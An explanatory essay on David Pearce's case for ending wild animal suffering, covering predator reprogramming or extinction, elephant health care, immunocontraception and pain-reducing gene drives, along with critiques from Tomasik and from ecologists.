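# David Pearce on wild animal suffering and reprogramming predators

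## Pearce's argument against predation and his two remedies

David Pearce (born 1959) is a British philosopher who argues that humans should use biotechnology to end suffering in every creature that can feel it, including wild animals. He is a transhumanist, someone who wants to use technology to change human nature, and he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association with Nick Bostrom in 1998. In his manifesto *The Hedonistic Imperative*, published online in 1995, he predicted that humanity's descendants would "rewrite the vertebrate genome, redesign the global ecosystem" and so abolish suffering everywhere. Pearce calls this aim the abolitionist project. He proposed replacing pain in wild animals with "gradients of bliss", so that a hurt animal would feel a dip in pleasure that steered it away from danger as pain does now.

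Wild animal suffering is the suffering of free-living animals, whether caused by hunger, disease, parasites, predators or humans. The very young probably bear most of it. *The ethics of wild animal suffering* (Moen 2016) traces this to how species breed. Some species, such as humans, have few young and look after each one, which biologists call K-selection. Others, mostly smaller animals, have dozens or hundreds of young a year and give each very little care, which is called r-selection. If a female breeds in only one season and bears 50 young, and the population holds steady, two of them live to replace her and her mate. The other 48 die first, many of hunger. If they become conscious soon after birth, dying makes up most of what they experience.

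Predators cause only part of this suffering. Moen thinks it is a small part, since disease, parasites and starvation usually kill more slowly. Pearce's best-known essay is nonetheless about predators, above all the big cats. Hardly anyone would miss parasites such as tapeworms, but people love big cats, and Pearce focused on them because he sees that love as perhaps the biggest challenge his project faces.

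### From the toddler to the zebra

That essay is *Reprogramming Predators*, which Pearce published on his BLTC Research websites in 2009 and last updated in 2015. He wrote it as a manifesto, with digressions on wildlife television and the Third Reich, but the argument underneath comes apart into steps:

1. Suffering is bad whoever feels it, and a being counts morally according to its degree of sentience, its capacity to feel.
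2. A zebra or a pig is roughly a human toddler's equal, both in intelligence and in its capacity to suffer.
3. People stop animals that kill humans. They put down the dog that killed a child and hunt the man-eating lion, protected species or not, while agreeing that neither animal is to blame.
4. Consistency requires similar protection for the zebra, once humans are able to give it.
5. Humans are gaining that ability, so leaving predation alone is becoming a choice for which they are responsible.

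It follows that humans should end predation when they have the means.

Pearce's argument depends mostly on the comparison with the toddler. He argues that panic, pain, hunger and thirst are among the most intense things anyone feels, and that the brain structures behind them are ancient and much alike across species. Abstract thought, which humans have and zebras mostly lack, barely feels like anything. He therefore rejects the common assumption that a less intelligent animal feels everything more faintly. A zebra that suffocates with a lion's jaws on its throat may well feel what a suffocating human feels.

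That is a sensible inference from anatomy, though nobody has measured it. The moral philosopher Jeff McMahan, who has made a separate case against predation, examines the doubts more closely in *The Moral Problem of Predation* (2015). Some prey may go numb, as badly wounded soldiers sometimes do, although people who have survived maulings also report agony. McMahan expects that a high proportion of kills involve great suffering. He adds that equal pain can still be worse for a person than for an animal, because it can keep the person from something valuable and harm them for decades afterward.

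In *Conservation Biology versus Compassionate Biology*, the slides of a 2012 talk, Pearce answers the objection that a toddler has decades ahead of it and a zebra does not. He argues that parents and doctors care no less for a toddler with a progressive disease who will never turn three, so people must value toddlers for what they already are. This counts against the claim that only potential matters, but it doesn't show that potential adds nothing. Someone could grant the zebra a great deal of protection and still rank the healthy child above it.

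In the same slides, Pearce defines antispeciesism precisely as the view that beings of *equal sentience* deserve equal weight, whatever their species. He expressly does not claim that members of different species deserve equal weight. In the essay, he gives the parasite that causes malaria little or no weight. He thinks cockroaches are dimly conscious at most, and would count it no great loss if all 4,000 or so species vanished from the wild. But he overreaches when he extends the toddler comparison to all animals with central nervous systems. That includes frogs and herring as well as pigs, and an argument that works for zebras doesn't necessarily work for herring.

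The man-eating lion is a clever example because it shows that we can stop a killer without blaming it. But a lion prevented from eating people can still live on zebra, while one prevented from eating any sentient creature would starve, along with its cubs. Pearce acknowledges this, saying that a compassionate lion in today's wild would die of hunger. His argument therefore has no practical use without a technology that changes what predators need or how many of them there are.

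The last step of Pearce's argument is that "with power comes complicity," as he told the journalist George Dvorsky in *Engineering Compassionate Ecosystems* (2014), an interview for the website io9. He said that watching a python smother a child would be almost as bad as killing the child. In *Reprogramming The Biosphere* (2020), another set of slides, he describes the level of suffering in nature as an "adjustable parameter" and asks the audience what setting they would choose.

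McMahan makes a weaker claim than Pearce. In *The Meat Eaters* (2010), an essay published by the National Humanities Center and the New York Times, he holds that the reason to prevent harm is weaker than the reason not to cause it. He concludes that humans have *a* reason to want carnivorous species gone, provided that their disappearance would not cause an ecological upheaval worse than predation itself. He proposes no programme of implants or wildlife parks, and his argument does not rely on Pearce's toddler comparison. It requires only that suffering is bad for whoever experiences it, no matter who inflicts it. Readers who do not accept Pearce's equivalence may still find McMahan's argument hard to reject.

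McMahan reports that the philosopher Alison Hills finds a duty to police predators so counter-intuitive that she counts it against utilitarianism, the theory that yields it. Pearce and McMahan both respond by trying to discredit the intuition. Pearce blames natural selection, which gave humans sympathy for their children but not for the animals their children eat, and wildlife films that cut from the chase to the carcass. McMahan compares present-day opinion about animals to white opinion about slavery in the antebellum South, which was uniform and self-interested. They have a point, but the same objection can be made to intuitions that support their view. McMahan appeals to the relief people feel when a herd of buffalo rescues a calf from lions, and evolution presumably helped shape that feeling too.

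### Extinction or reprogramming

Pearce describes two ways to end predation. The simpler is to let predators die out. Wildlife managers would give every carnivore a long-acting contraceptive, so lions, for example, would live out their lives without having cubs rather than being killed. Without predators, zebra, buffalo and wildebeest would multiply until they starved, so the managers would also give herbivores contraceptives selectively, to keep their numbers at what the land can feed. Pearce points to elephants in South Africa's Kruger National Park, where contraception offered an alternative to culling.

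He supports this with an argument from opportunity cost. Food and space are finite, so a world with lions has less room for something else. Anyone who wants lions to exist must therefore think they are better than the peaceful herbivores that could have lived in their place. Pearce accepts that the same comparison applies to human beings.

Reprogramming keeps the predators and changes what they do. It has several parts, and Pearce treats them as a menu more than a sequence:

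- **Implants.** Researchers have made remote-controlled rats by placing electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres, so that the rat follows an operator's instructions because following them feels good. Pearce would fit predators with similar electrodes, plus small cameras and GPS trackers, and have computers reward them for leaving other animals alone. At no point would the device cause pain.
- **Genes.** Between 2002 and 2004 a lioness in central Kenya, whom people named Kamunyak, adopted baby oryxes at least six times. She guarded them from leopards and other lions, and sometimes let a mother oryx come and feed her calf. Pearce infers that genetic changes could turn a lion's nurturing behaviour towards its present prey.
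- **Food.** A lion that doesn't hunt still needs meat. Humans would supply it with meat grown from cells, unless they altered its digestion as well.
- **Prey.** Zebras would no longer need their terror of lions, and genes, drugs or electrodes could remove it. The parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* already makes infected rodents seek out places that smell of cat.

These precedents offer only limited support for Pearce's proposal. Steering one rat is very different from suppressing a hungry lion's hunting drive for its whole life, and an implant isn't heritable, so every new cub would need surgery. Kamunyak's case shows that a lion can, at least once, treat an antelope as young, but not that anyone could breed lions to do so. In the essay, Pearce put the necessary expertise "a few decades away at most", but *The Hedonistic Imperative (2026)*, an unsigned successor manifesto on his website, treats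 the end of predation as a project of several centuries.

It is not clear which of the two remedies Pearce prefers. In the essay he predicts that lions will one day survive only in digital archives, then adds that "prediction is not advocacy". Yet a page earlier, in a passage comparing people's fascination with big cats to their fascination with SS uniforms, he says that some monstrous life-forms belong in the archives for good. In 2014 he told Dvorsky that he was not convinced such species need to survive "in any shape or form", even reprogrammed, but then said "let's assume otherwise" and described the reprogrammed version.

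Pearce seems untroubled by extinction. On his view only individuals have interests, so nothing is lost if lions painlessly stop being born. He offers reprogramming predators as an alternative for people who can't bear to lose them. This position is coherent, and more radical than the essay's disclaimer suggests.

### The 2024 case for herbivorisation

*Nature without Suffering* (Bruers, Davis and colleagues, 2024), which has Pearce among its six authors, argues for one of Pearce's two remedies, "herbivorisation", which means turning predator species into plant eaters over many generations. The lead author, the economist Stijn Bruers, had earlier opposed the genetic reprogramming of predators because he ranked biodiversity far above well-being. Paez (2015) replied to that earlier article in *Intuitions Gone Astray*.

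The moral argument starts from the scale of predation. Bruers and colleagues cite an estimate that it accounts for 55% of deaths among land vertebrates, which makes it the leading cause. This is compatible with Moen's view that predation is a small part of suffering, since a count of deaths doesn't measure how long each one takes. Each predator also harms many victims. Bruers and colleagues ask the reader to imagine aliens who evolved on a planet without predators and then engineered some. Most people would be horrified, which is meant to show that only habit makes them accept predation on Earth.

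The paper then compares herbivorisation with the alternatives. Bramble (2020) defends killing predators painlessly because this would protect living prey at once. Bruers and colleagues concede that herbivorisation is slower, but prefer it because predators would keep their lives and their young, people could still watch bears, and evolutionary lineages would survive. It would also be easier to reverse if it went wrong. They reject sterilising predators, which is Pearce's own extinction scenario of 2009, because it would end lineages and be harder to reverse. Fencing predators off from prey and feeding them meat substitutes would be expensive forever and would confine animals that now roam. The only alternative they accept, as a stopgap, is robots that look like prey and dispense cultured meat when a predator catches them.

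They also reject dulling the pain and fear of prey as a solution in its own right, because people who can't feel pain pile up injuries without noticing, and because there is something perverse about altering victims so that they no longer mind. They compare this to altering humans to accept slavery. The 2009 plan included both fearless zebras and implants. The paper drops the implants too, because it defines herbivorisation as a change in offspring. An existing lion stays as it is, and its descendants differ from it a little more in each generation.

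The proposed tools are the gene editor CRISPR, gene drives (genetic elements that more than half of an animal's offspring inherit) and selective breeding. Reprogramming predators would require changing their teeth, jaws, chewing muscles, gut and temperament, and perhaps also modifying plants to contain more protein.

Bruers and colleagues' evidence that predators could become plant-eaters is mainly that evolution has already produced this change. The giant panda, the red panda and the kinkajou belong to the order Carnivora and live mostly or wholly on plants. Plant-eating dinosaurs had meat-eating ancestors, and every plant-eating land vertebrate descends from predatory fish. These cases show that the change is biologically possible, but they are much weaker evidence that humans could bring it about on purpose, in species after species, on a timescale they could plan for. In the only experiment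 Bruers and colleagues cite on shifting a mammal's diet by selection, researchers bred omnivorous voles to be more predatory. They say the ecological evidence is too preliminary for strong conclusions and call for research first.

They take on a long list of objections. Two of the answers deserve a closer look here.

The research would harm predators in laboratories. The authors reply that prey suffer far more, and that predators "effectively" violate the rights of prey even though a lion has no duties. They say it makes no difference to a zebra whether its killer is a moral agent. This is true, and it shows that the zebra has a strong interest in staying alive, but it doesn't show that the lion has forfeited any rights. The authors acknowledge that they are assuming this.

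They apply a "reversal test" to fears of unforeseen damage. If turning predators into herbivores would make things worse, they ask, would turning herbivores into predators make things better? If neither change would improve things, the present amount of predation must happen to be the best possible, which would be an odd coincidence, since evolution doesn't aim at welfare. The test is good at exposing plain attachment to the status quo. A cautious critic, though, needn't believe that the present state is optimal, only that a large change in a poorly understood system is more likely to hurt than to help, whichever way it goes. The authors reply that doctors and central banks also intervene in systems they only partly understand. Doctors, however, can try a treatment on a few patients before giving it to everyone.

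Carnivory might also evolve again. Bruers and colleagues would monitor for that and step in, which means that humans could never quite walk away.

### Three moral objections

Pearce answers the objection that an altered lion is no longer a lion by comparing lions with humans. Nature shaped men to hunt and fight, he argues, yet nobody thinks a man loses his essence by wearing clothes and giving up killing. He also questions the value of a lion's nature. When a male lion takes over a pride, he kills his predecessor's cubs, and about a third of all cubs die this way. Bruers and colleagues add that no individual lion's nature would change, since the change happens between generations.

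These replies answer the complaint that someone wrongs the lion, but not the view that the world is better for having real lions in it. McMahan is more useful here, partly because he changed his mind. In 2010 he doubted that species have value in themselves, because biologists can't agree on where one stops and the next begins, and he saw no reason to value donkeys as a group above mules merely because donkeys can breed. By 2015 he accepted that there is generally a loss when a species disappears. But people would let a man-eating species die out to save the villagers it preyed on, so this loss can be outweighed, and preventing enough animal suffering could outweigh it too. Erler, in *Should we rid the world of carnivores if we could?*, thinks that McMahan's 2010 essay dismissed the loss too quickly, and argues that, if it comes to a choice, we should modify the animals and keep most of what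 people admire in them, even if the result is only a "vion" or a "viger". That seems right, and it is also the strongest argument for the position Pearce reached in 2024 over the one he held in 2014.

One objection is that humans should not play God or impose their values on animals. Pearce answers that humans already interfere with nature constantly, through habitat destruction, captive breeding and rewilding, so the question is which principles should guide them. He adds that it is not a human prejudice to think suffocation is terrible, since the fleeing zebra finds it terrible too. McMahan observes that the charge of playing God is backwards, because it condemns people who change nature for moral reasons and excuses those who do the same damage as a side effect. The philosopher Tom Regan put the objection more carefully when he called animals "other nations" that wildlife managers should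 leave alone. Moen replies that a tiger is as foreign to a gazelle as any human is.

These arguments show that concern for wild animals isn't presumptuous in itself, but part of the objection remains. The zebra doesn't want to die and the lion wants to hunt, so whoever settles that conflict brings in a judgement that neither animal holds. Pearce's electrodes would make the lion content with the outcome, but the lion wouldn't have agreed to it. This fits poorly with the slavery comparison that he and his co-authors later used against altering prey.

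The objection that factory farming should come first is hardly disputed. Pearce's own essay puts a worldwide shift to veganism before any intervention on predators, and he expects cheap cultured meat to bring that shift about, helped by moral argument. McMahan says our primary duty is to stop tormenting animals for food. Erler thinks suffering on farms is more urgent and more realistic to tackle. The objection is correct about priorities, but it isn't a reason to reject Pearce's aim.

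It also can't postpone every decision. McMahan's example is the Siberian tiger. Only a few hundred remain, so their disappearance would probably change little in the surrounding ecosystem. Conservationists could let them dwindle or restore them across their old range, but restoring them means choosing more terror and early death for the deer and boar that live there now. Moen would stop such reintroductions altogether, and he points out that campaigners could spend the money saved on other goals.

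## Fertility control, animal health care and gene drives

Hunger, disease and predators keep most wild populations from growing, so anyone who removes one of these checks has to supply another. Critics say that Pearce forgets this, and that if people feed a starving herd through the winter, it will have more young in spring and the next famine will be worse. In *Compassionate Biology* (BLTC, 2016, updated 2021), Pearce replies that people once made the same prediction about famine relief in sub-Saharan Africa. He says the solution there is to combine food aid with family planning, and he wants to do the same for animals.

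The comparison is fair up to a point. Feeding without contraception would probably fail, and Pearce doesn't propose it. But people can plan their own families, while animals, as he concedes, can't use contraception on their own initiative. Humans would have to manage every new generation for as long as they wanted the population to stay fed.

### Contraception by vaccine

Pearce's main tool is immunocontraception, a vaccine that makes an animal's immune system temporarily prevent pregnancy. The best-known version contains proteins from the outer coat of pig eggs. The antibodies a vaccinated female makes against these proteins also stick to the coat of her own eggs and keep sperm out. The antibodies fade, so she needs boosters. Wildlife managers already use such vaccines on wild horses in the United States and on elephants in South African reserves, often with a dart gun so they don't have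 to catch the animal.

Pearce (2015), in *A Welfare State for Elephants?*, puts the growth of elephant herds in good conditions at 4 to 5% a year, which doubles a herd in 14 to 18 years. He also reports that 5 or 6% of elephants between weaning and about age 50 die each year. To grow that fast despite those deaths, a herd must add young elephants at roughly 10% a year, so contraception would have to prevent nearly half of them to hold the herd steady.

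But Pearce also wants to prevent the deaths. If health care halved the deaths, contraception would have to prevent nearly three-quarters of those young. In any population of constant size, births equal deaths, so the longer the animals live, the fewer young they can have.

Fertility control looks manageable for elephants, which are easy to find and usually bear one calf at a time, but it is unworkable for most small animals. If a female bears 50 young and two survive, managers would have to prevent the other 48 births, and they could not find the animals to dart them.

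Some animal advocates object that contraception violates an animal's freedom to breed. Pearce answers that without it, an elephant may watch her calf starve in a ruined habitat, or rangers may shoot whole elephant families to protect the vegetation. This is a good answer where the land already has as many elephants as it can support, and he would use the vaccine only there.

### A welfare state for elephants

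The elephant plan is Pearce's most detailed proposal for health care in the wild. He chose elephants partly on moral grounds. The African elephant has the largest brain of any land animal, at just over five kilograms, and he thinks elephants are at least as sentient as human toddlers. The practical reasons are more persuasive. Elephants are popular, they eat plants, and healthy adults have no predators except humans, so helping them doesn't require choosing between predator and prey. The treatments also exist, at least in principle.

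Pearce puts the number of African elephants at about 500,000 and the cost of their care at up to $5,000 each a year, or $2.5 billion a year for all of them. Every elephant would get a tracking device, vaccinations and, where necessary, contraception. People would then mostly leave the elephants alone, except at the stages of life when elephants tend to die.

An elephant's first three years are the most dangerous. Depending on the place and conditions, from under 10% to more than half of calves die in that time, from predators, disease, hunger, drowning or getting stuck in mud. Orphans under two or three rarely survive alone, and Pearce would expand the elephant orphanages that a few countries already have.

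In a drought, elephants die more often of hunger and heat than of thirst, because they are reluctant to leave a known water source to look for food. Pearce would maintain artificial waterholes and bring food to the herds that gather there. A grown bush elephant eats over 200 kilograms of plants a day, so feeding a thousand for 100 days would take over 20,000 tonnes.

Old elephants starve because they can no longer chew properly. An elephant usually gets six sets of molars, and the last wears out in its late fifties. Pearce proposes giving them false teeth, which he expects to be better value than tracking or contraception, since one set could last for decades.

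Pearce admits that the budget is a rough estimate. The only unit cost he gives is "at most, a few hundred dollars" per elephant for the chip, genome sequencing, vaccinations, tracking and contraception, and some of that is a one-off expense. At $400 per elephant, this comes to $200 million, less than a tenth of the $2.5 billion total. He gives no breakdown for the rest, which has to cover vets, an air ambulance, emergency food and dentistry. He thinks the total may be too high, because most elephants would need little help in a normal year. But he can't estimate the cost of corruption or bureaucracy, and nobody knows how long an elephant with good teeth would live or what its care in old age would cost.

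The timetable is the least believable part. Pearce suggests that full coverage of Africa might take one or two years with an international consensus. Even over two years, teams would have to find, sedate and equip nearly 700 elephants every day.

Still, the individual treatments are plausible, and a single reserve could try them without waiting for the rest of the continent. But the plan can't extend to most wild animals. Pearce accepted this in 2015, when he wrote that similar care for smaller mammals was decades away. Gene drives then led him to reverse his order of priorities, and he now argues that fast-breeding animals are cheaper and quicker to help than elephants.

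### How a gene drive spreads

An animal normally has two versions of each chromosome, one from each parent, and passes on one of them at random. A new gene on one chromosome therefore reaches half of its offspring. A gene drive beats those odds. The usual design, which *Assessing target genes for homing suppression gene drive* explains, contains an enzyme that cuts DNA, called Cas9, and a guide RNA that directs the enzyme to a chosen site. It works like this:

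1. An animal inherits the drive on one chromosome and an ordinary version of the other.
2. In the cells that produce its eggs or sperm, Cas9 cuts the ordinary chromosome at the matching site.
3. The cell repairs the cut by using the intact chromosome as a template, which copies the drive across.
4. Both chromosomes now carry the drive, so nearly all the offspring inherit it, and the same thing happens in their own eggs and sperm.

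A short formula gives the speed. Let *q* be the drive's frequency, meaning the share of the relevant chromosomes in the population that carry it. Let *c* be the copying rate, the share of ordinary chromosomes that the drive converts in animals with one of each. If animals mate at random and the drive does them no harm, the frequency in the next generation is

q′ = q + cq(1 − q)

When *c* is zero, the frequency stays where it is, as it does for any harmless ordinary gene. With a copying rate of 0.95, a drive that starts at 1% spreads as follows:

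| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 1% | 2% | 4% | 7% | 14% | 25% | 42% | 65% | 87% | 98% |

That copying rate is realistic for mosquitoes. *Compound effector genes suppress malaria parasite infections in gene-drive population modification strains* (March 2026) reports that 95 to 100% of offspring inherited the drive in four strains, which implies a copying rate of 0.9 to 1.

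Nine generations take about a year in an insect that breeds every six weeks, and over two centuries in elephants. Pearce similarly estimates two or three years for a fast-breeding insect, two or three decades for a small vertebrate, and two or three centuries for elephants. He was right to allow extra time, because a drive that starts in one chromosome in 10,000 needs about seven more generations, and animals on different continents don't mate at random.

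The assumption that the drive does no harm is weaker. House mice have a natural drive called the *t*-haplotype, which male carriers pass to 90 to 100% of their young. Yet according to *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, only 0 to about 30% of the mice in a population carry it, because mice with two copies die or are sterile.

Resistance is another problem. Sometimes the cell repairs the cut without copying the drive, leaving a small mutation that stops the guide RNA from recognising the site. *CRISPR technologies for the control and study of malaria-transmitting anopheline mosquitoes*, a 2025 review, describes a drive that reached a frequency of 97% in mosquitoes before resistant versions of the gene outcompeted it.

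Researchers have had more success with *doublesex*, a gene that mosquitoes need for normal sexual development. *Advancements and Future Prospects of CRISPR-Cas-Based Population Replacement Strategies* reports that a drive targeting this gene spread from 12.5% to 100% within 12 generations in cages. Few mutations appeared at the target site. Pearce suggests the same tactic of targeting a site where resistance would badly harm the animal. It is harder to see how that would work for pain, because a mutation that blocks a low-pain drive and leaves the animal with ordinary pain might well help it.

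### Less pain through one gene

Pearce's example is SCN9A, a gene for a sodium channel called Nav1.7 in the nerves that transmit pain. Some rare mutations disable the channel, and people born with them feel no pain at all, which is dangerous. Other variants make people unusually sensitive to pain or unusually tolerant of it without doing much other damage. Pearce proposes finding variants that increase tolerance and using gene drives to spread them through whole species. He wants a "low pain" living world, in which an injured animal would still notice and protect its injury but would suffer less. He mentions genes linked to mood as later candidates.

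A low-pain variant would avoid the unnoticed injuries that Pearce and his co-authors warned of in 2024, but their objection to altering victims would still apply.

Pearce also presents the plan as oddly conservative. The drive would spread a variant that had already arisen naturally, so a pain-tolerant mouse would still be a mouse, just as a pain-tolerant human is still a human. This is a stronger reply to people who worry about a species' essence than any he can give for a plant-eating lion.

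Pearce puts the price at around $10,000 per species or less, and "several hundred million dollars" for all non-human life, plus several million a year for maintenance. These figures are consistent only if the number of species is small. At $10,000 each, $500 million pays for 50,000 species, roughly the number of vertebrates. But he explicitly includes insects and marine invertebrates, and every additional million species would add $10 billion.

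Pearce's figure of $10,000 is much too low. It may cover the laboratory tools, but not the work of finding the right variant, testing it and getting permission to release it. Imperial College London's *Mosquito modification programme aiming to eliminate malaria receives US$15m* reports funding of 1,500 times that amount for three years of work towards an application for early field trials of one mosquito strain. A pain drive for a mouse might cost less than a malaria programme, but surely not a thousand times less.

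Pearce treats the risks more carefully than the costs. Nav1.7 also carries smell signals, and the variants that dull pain are associated with a weaker sense of smell, which could be disastrous for an animal that finds food and mates by scent. He wonders whether animals that feel less pain would also feel less for each other. He expects gene drives to break down over time and need replacing. He thinks people are more likely to use the technology for terrorism or war than for animal welfare, and describes mosquitoes that carry a gene for a deadly toxin.

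Pearce's safeguards include computer modelling, pilot studies and long-term monitoring. Field trials would begin with low-pain animals that lack a working drive, so the change couldn't spread through the whole population. Regulators might also require a second drive, held in reserve, to reverse the first. These precautions are sensible, but they would add to the cost, which is another reason not to believe the estimated price.

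### Tomasik's objections

Brian Tomasik, who shares Pearce's concern for wild animals, responds to him on the website Reducing Suffering. He thinks humans will almost certainly never agree to use gene drives this way, and he doubts that the plan would work biologically even if they did.

His best evidence comes from mice. People without working Nav1.7 can be otherwise healthy, but mice without it normally die soon after birth, apparently because they fail to feed. One research team kept some alive by crossing them with hardier strains and feeding them by hand, but only 130 of about 2,450 newborns reached adulthood. Better procedures raised survival to around 20%, still with intensive care that wild mice would not get.

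The experiment doesn't refute Pearce, because those mice had lost the channel entirely and he proposes milder variants. An animal with a less active channel might feed normally. But Tomasik's broader point still holds, because the same gene behaves differently in different species. Researchers found that rodents and primates differ in how much Nav1.7 they make and where. A variant that is harmless in people could be useless or lethal in a mouse, so variants would have to be tested in each species, which would take a good deal of animal experimentation. Pearce himself says that well-controlled comparisons across species are lacking.

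Tomasik also asks why, if animals could do just as well with less pain, evolution hasn't already reduced it. One answer in Pearce's essay is that natural selection can't reach some useful traits because the intermediate steps would be harmful. No animal has wheels, for instance. This answer doesn't work for SCN9A. Pearce presents it as an advantage that the pain-tolerant variants already exist, but that means selection has had the chance to spread them. If they are still rare, the most likely explanations are that they put the animal at a disadvantage or make no difference to its survival, and Pearce needs the second to be true.

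If the variant puts its carriers at a disadvantage, a drive could still spread it through one species, but Tomasik expects unaltered competitors to replace that species over time. To prevent this, humans would have to alter all the competitors together, and perhaps their predators too. Since a drive spreads over generations, mice would change much faster than elephants in the same park. This objection is strong, but it depends on the size of the disadvantage, which nobody has measured.

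His last objection is that governments would have to approve gene drives, probably at an international level, and people who hesitate to use them against malaria won't accept them to make wild mice more comfortable. He also argues that rogue releases would only turn the public against the cause.

Tomasik doesn't want to abandon the subject, which he calls a "high-risk stock" that belongs in a larger portfolio, but he prefers a gene drive that makes animals have smaller litters. Litter size is much easier to measure than pain, and the animals might behave much as before. Smaller litters would also address the early deaths that neither a dart gun nor a pain gene can prevent. He warns that even this change would affect a species' ability to compete.

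Pearce also sees some value in talking about gene drives, because a possible method at least gets people to consider the moral question. He said in 2016 that sympathetic people "switch off" when helping small animals sounds impossible, which was one reason he had mostly focused on elephants. In *When Are We Obligated To Edit Wild Creatures?*, the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who helped introduce the idea of CRISPR gene drives in 2014, asks whether people who could prevent animal suffering but choose not to are responsible for it.

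### Gene drives in late 2026

Nobody has yet released a gene drive mosquito in the wild, as Target Malaria's *Common questions about gene drive, answered* confirmed in March 2026. In August, Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* reported that none had still been released in Africa. Target Malaria, a consortium that wants to reduce the populations of malaria-carrying mosquitoes, hopes to start field trials in an African country by 2030.

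The science of gene drives is further along than the politics. *Gene-drive-capable mosquitoes suppress patient-derived malaria in Tanzania* (Habtewold, Lwetoijera et al., 2025) describes the first such mosquitoes engineered in Africa. The researchers put a malaria-blocking gene in one strain and the Cas9 enzyme in another, so neither can spread by itself. When they crossed the two, about 94% of the later offspring inherited the blocking gene, compared with 48% without Cas9. The gene worked against parasites from naturally infected children, but the mosquitoes laid fewer eggs and died sooner. Imperial College London plans to test the blocking gene alone before adding any drive, and the first field trials could begin as early as the start of 2027.

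Events in Burkina Faso support Tomasik's political pessimism. In August 2025 Target Malaria released 16,000 mosquitoes there that carried a gene for producing mostly male offspring, but no gene drive. The project had biosafety and environmental approvals and the consent of local communities, but the authorities shut it down about a week later. They also sent a team to spray the release area with insecticide, according to the Ugandan magazine The Independent. False rumours that the mosquitoes would spread disease and sterilise people had helped to turn the public against the project. This was a modest trial aimed at malaria, which killed about 610,000 people in 2024, and a gene drive meant to reduce wild animal suffering would lack that justification.

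Mice matter more for Pearce's plan because they are mammals and breed quickly, but progress with them is slower. Gierus, Birand and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging a natural murine meiotic drive to suppress invasive populations*, combined the natural *t*-haplotype with CRISPR in laboratory mice to make females infertile. In the team's simulations, about 250 altered mice could wipe out 200,000 on an island in around 20 years, according to *World first technology to suppress invasive mice*, an announcement by the Australian research agency CSIRO. That is close to the two or three decades Pearce gives for a small vertebrate, but it is a simulated result for a single island.

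Four years later, Verma, Akbari and Marshall (2026) report in *Y-linked editors for invasive rodent control* that no genetic tool for controlling rodents is ready for the field. Standard CRISPR drives copy themselves too rarely in mice and often produce resistance. The researchers favour a Y-linked editor, which is not a gene drive. It sits on the male's Y chromosome, makes his daughters infertile or unable to survive, and has little effect outside the release area. In their simulations, releasing 350 altered males a month eliminates an island population of 10,000 mice within five years.

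That adds up to as many as 21,000 released mice, more than twice the number on the island. Mosquito researchers are also developing self-limiting designs. In *A male-drive female-sterile system*, Strampelli, Willis and colleagues (2025) eliminated caged populations with one, but they had to release it repeatedly. Regulators have good reason to prefer tools that stay where they are released. Pearce's low cost estimate, however, depends on a drive that spreads through a whole species after a single release.

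Animals could still benefit from this work, because the poisons that now control invasive rodents cause severe suffering and making the rodents infertile would be much kinder. But the purpose of the work is to get rid of mice, not to improve their lives, and research on gene drives that target pain has barely begun. The claims on Pearce's website have also become more cautious. In 2016 he wrote that a species' level of distress could in principle be set. HedWeb's *Compassionate Biology* (2026), an unsigned successor to that essay, calls altering pain genes "a long-range research target, not an imminent application."

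## Ecological and conservationist criticism

Even if every contraceptive and gene drive in Pearce's plans worked as he hopes, the treated animals would still share their habitat with thousands of other species, and ecologists worry about the effects on those species. Many conservationists would object even if nothing went wrong, because they think wild nature is worth keeping for its own sake. Research could settle some of the ecological questions, such as what happens to a riverbank when its wolves disappear, but it can't settle whether wild nature has that value.

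### What predators do

Pearce's critics fear that without predators, herbivores could strip the vegetation that other animals depend on. When a wolf kills an elk or frightens it away from a stream, it spares the young willows that the elk would have eaten there. Ecologists call this effect of predators on plants, through their prey, a trophic cascade.

The best-known case is Yellowstone National Park, where wolves returned in 1995–96. Ripple, Beschta and colleagues (2025), in *The strength of the Yellowstone trophic cascade after wolf reintroduction*, estimated that the crown volume of willows, the space their branches and leaves fill, had grown by about 1,500%. According to the Conservation Biology Institute's *Wolves transform Yellowstone's landscape*, the data came from 25 streamside sites between 2001 and 2020. It credits the growth to the recovery of wolves and other large carnivores,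 along with other factors.

Daniel MacNulty's team called this conclusion invalid in *Flawed analysis invalidates claim of a strong Yellowstone trophic cascade* (2025). The team objected that Ripple and colleagues derived volume from height. A willow that keeps its shape as it grows only has to become two and a half times as tall to fill sixteen times the space, a 1,500% increase. The team also said that Ripple and colleagues compared plots that didn't match, so some of the apparent growth may be a difference between places. Ripple told IFLScience, for *Yellowstone's wolves and the controversy racking ecologists right now*, that crown volume is a good way to capture a plant's size and growth.

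The dispute is about the size of the effect. In a 2026 response to related work on the park's forests, MacNulty's team accepted that a trophic cascade had occurred, but "not the magnitude of strength claimed", ScienceAlert reported. Wolves also aren't the only influence on the willows. In a 2013 study listed in the National Park Service's *The Big Scientific Debate*, Marshall, Hobbs and Cooper concluded that stream hydrology limits the willows' recovery.

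Pearce told Dvorsky that predators keep herbivore populations in check much as malaria-carrying mosquitoes keep human populations in check, and that the question is whether intelligent moral agents can do it better. The comparison works morally, since nobody defends malaria as a form of population control, but contraception would replace only part of what predators do.

Contraception can limit the numbers of large animals, but more slowly than wolves do, because an elk on contraceptives goes on browsing for years. It also can't move a herd off a riverbank, as fear of wolves may do. Ecologists disagree about how much this fear matters in Yellowstone, but if it matters a lot, Pearce's 2009 idea of removing the prey's fear would make the browsing damage worse. People would then have to herd the animals or fence off the young trees.

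Reprogramming predators could also spread disease. Where people reduced the numbers of lions and leopards in parts of sub-Saharan Africa, baboons multiplied and helped to spread intestinal parasites among humans, according to the University of British Columbia. Managers could give the baboons contraceptives too, and perhaps worming drugs, but they would have to keep doing so permanently. Scavengers would also need help, because a herd of constant size leaves fewer carcasses for vultures and beetles each year when its animals live longer. Pearce could presumably feed the vultures cultured meat, as he would the lions.

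Bruers and colleagues think the danger is exaggerated. They point out that cascades vary in strength, that strong ones are often short-lived, and that plants have their own chemical and physical defences. Animals eat less than 20% of plant matter on land. Some rodents breed less when crowded. Elephants, rhinos and hippos face little predation, yet generally don't overrun their habitats. No known law of ecology rules out a stable ecosystem made up only of plants and plant-eaters.

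The culling in Kruger National Park makes elephants an awkward example. Stability also doesn't guarantee welfare, since an ecosystem may be stable while its animals starve if hunger, rather than predators, limits their population. The paper does accept that fertility control might still be necessary.

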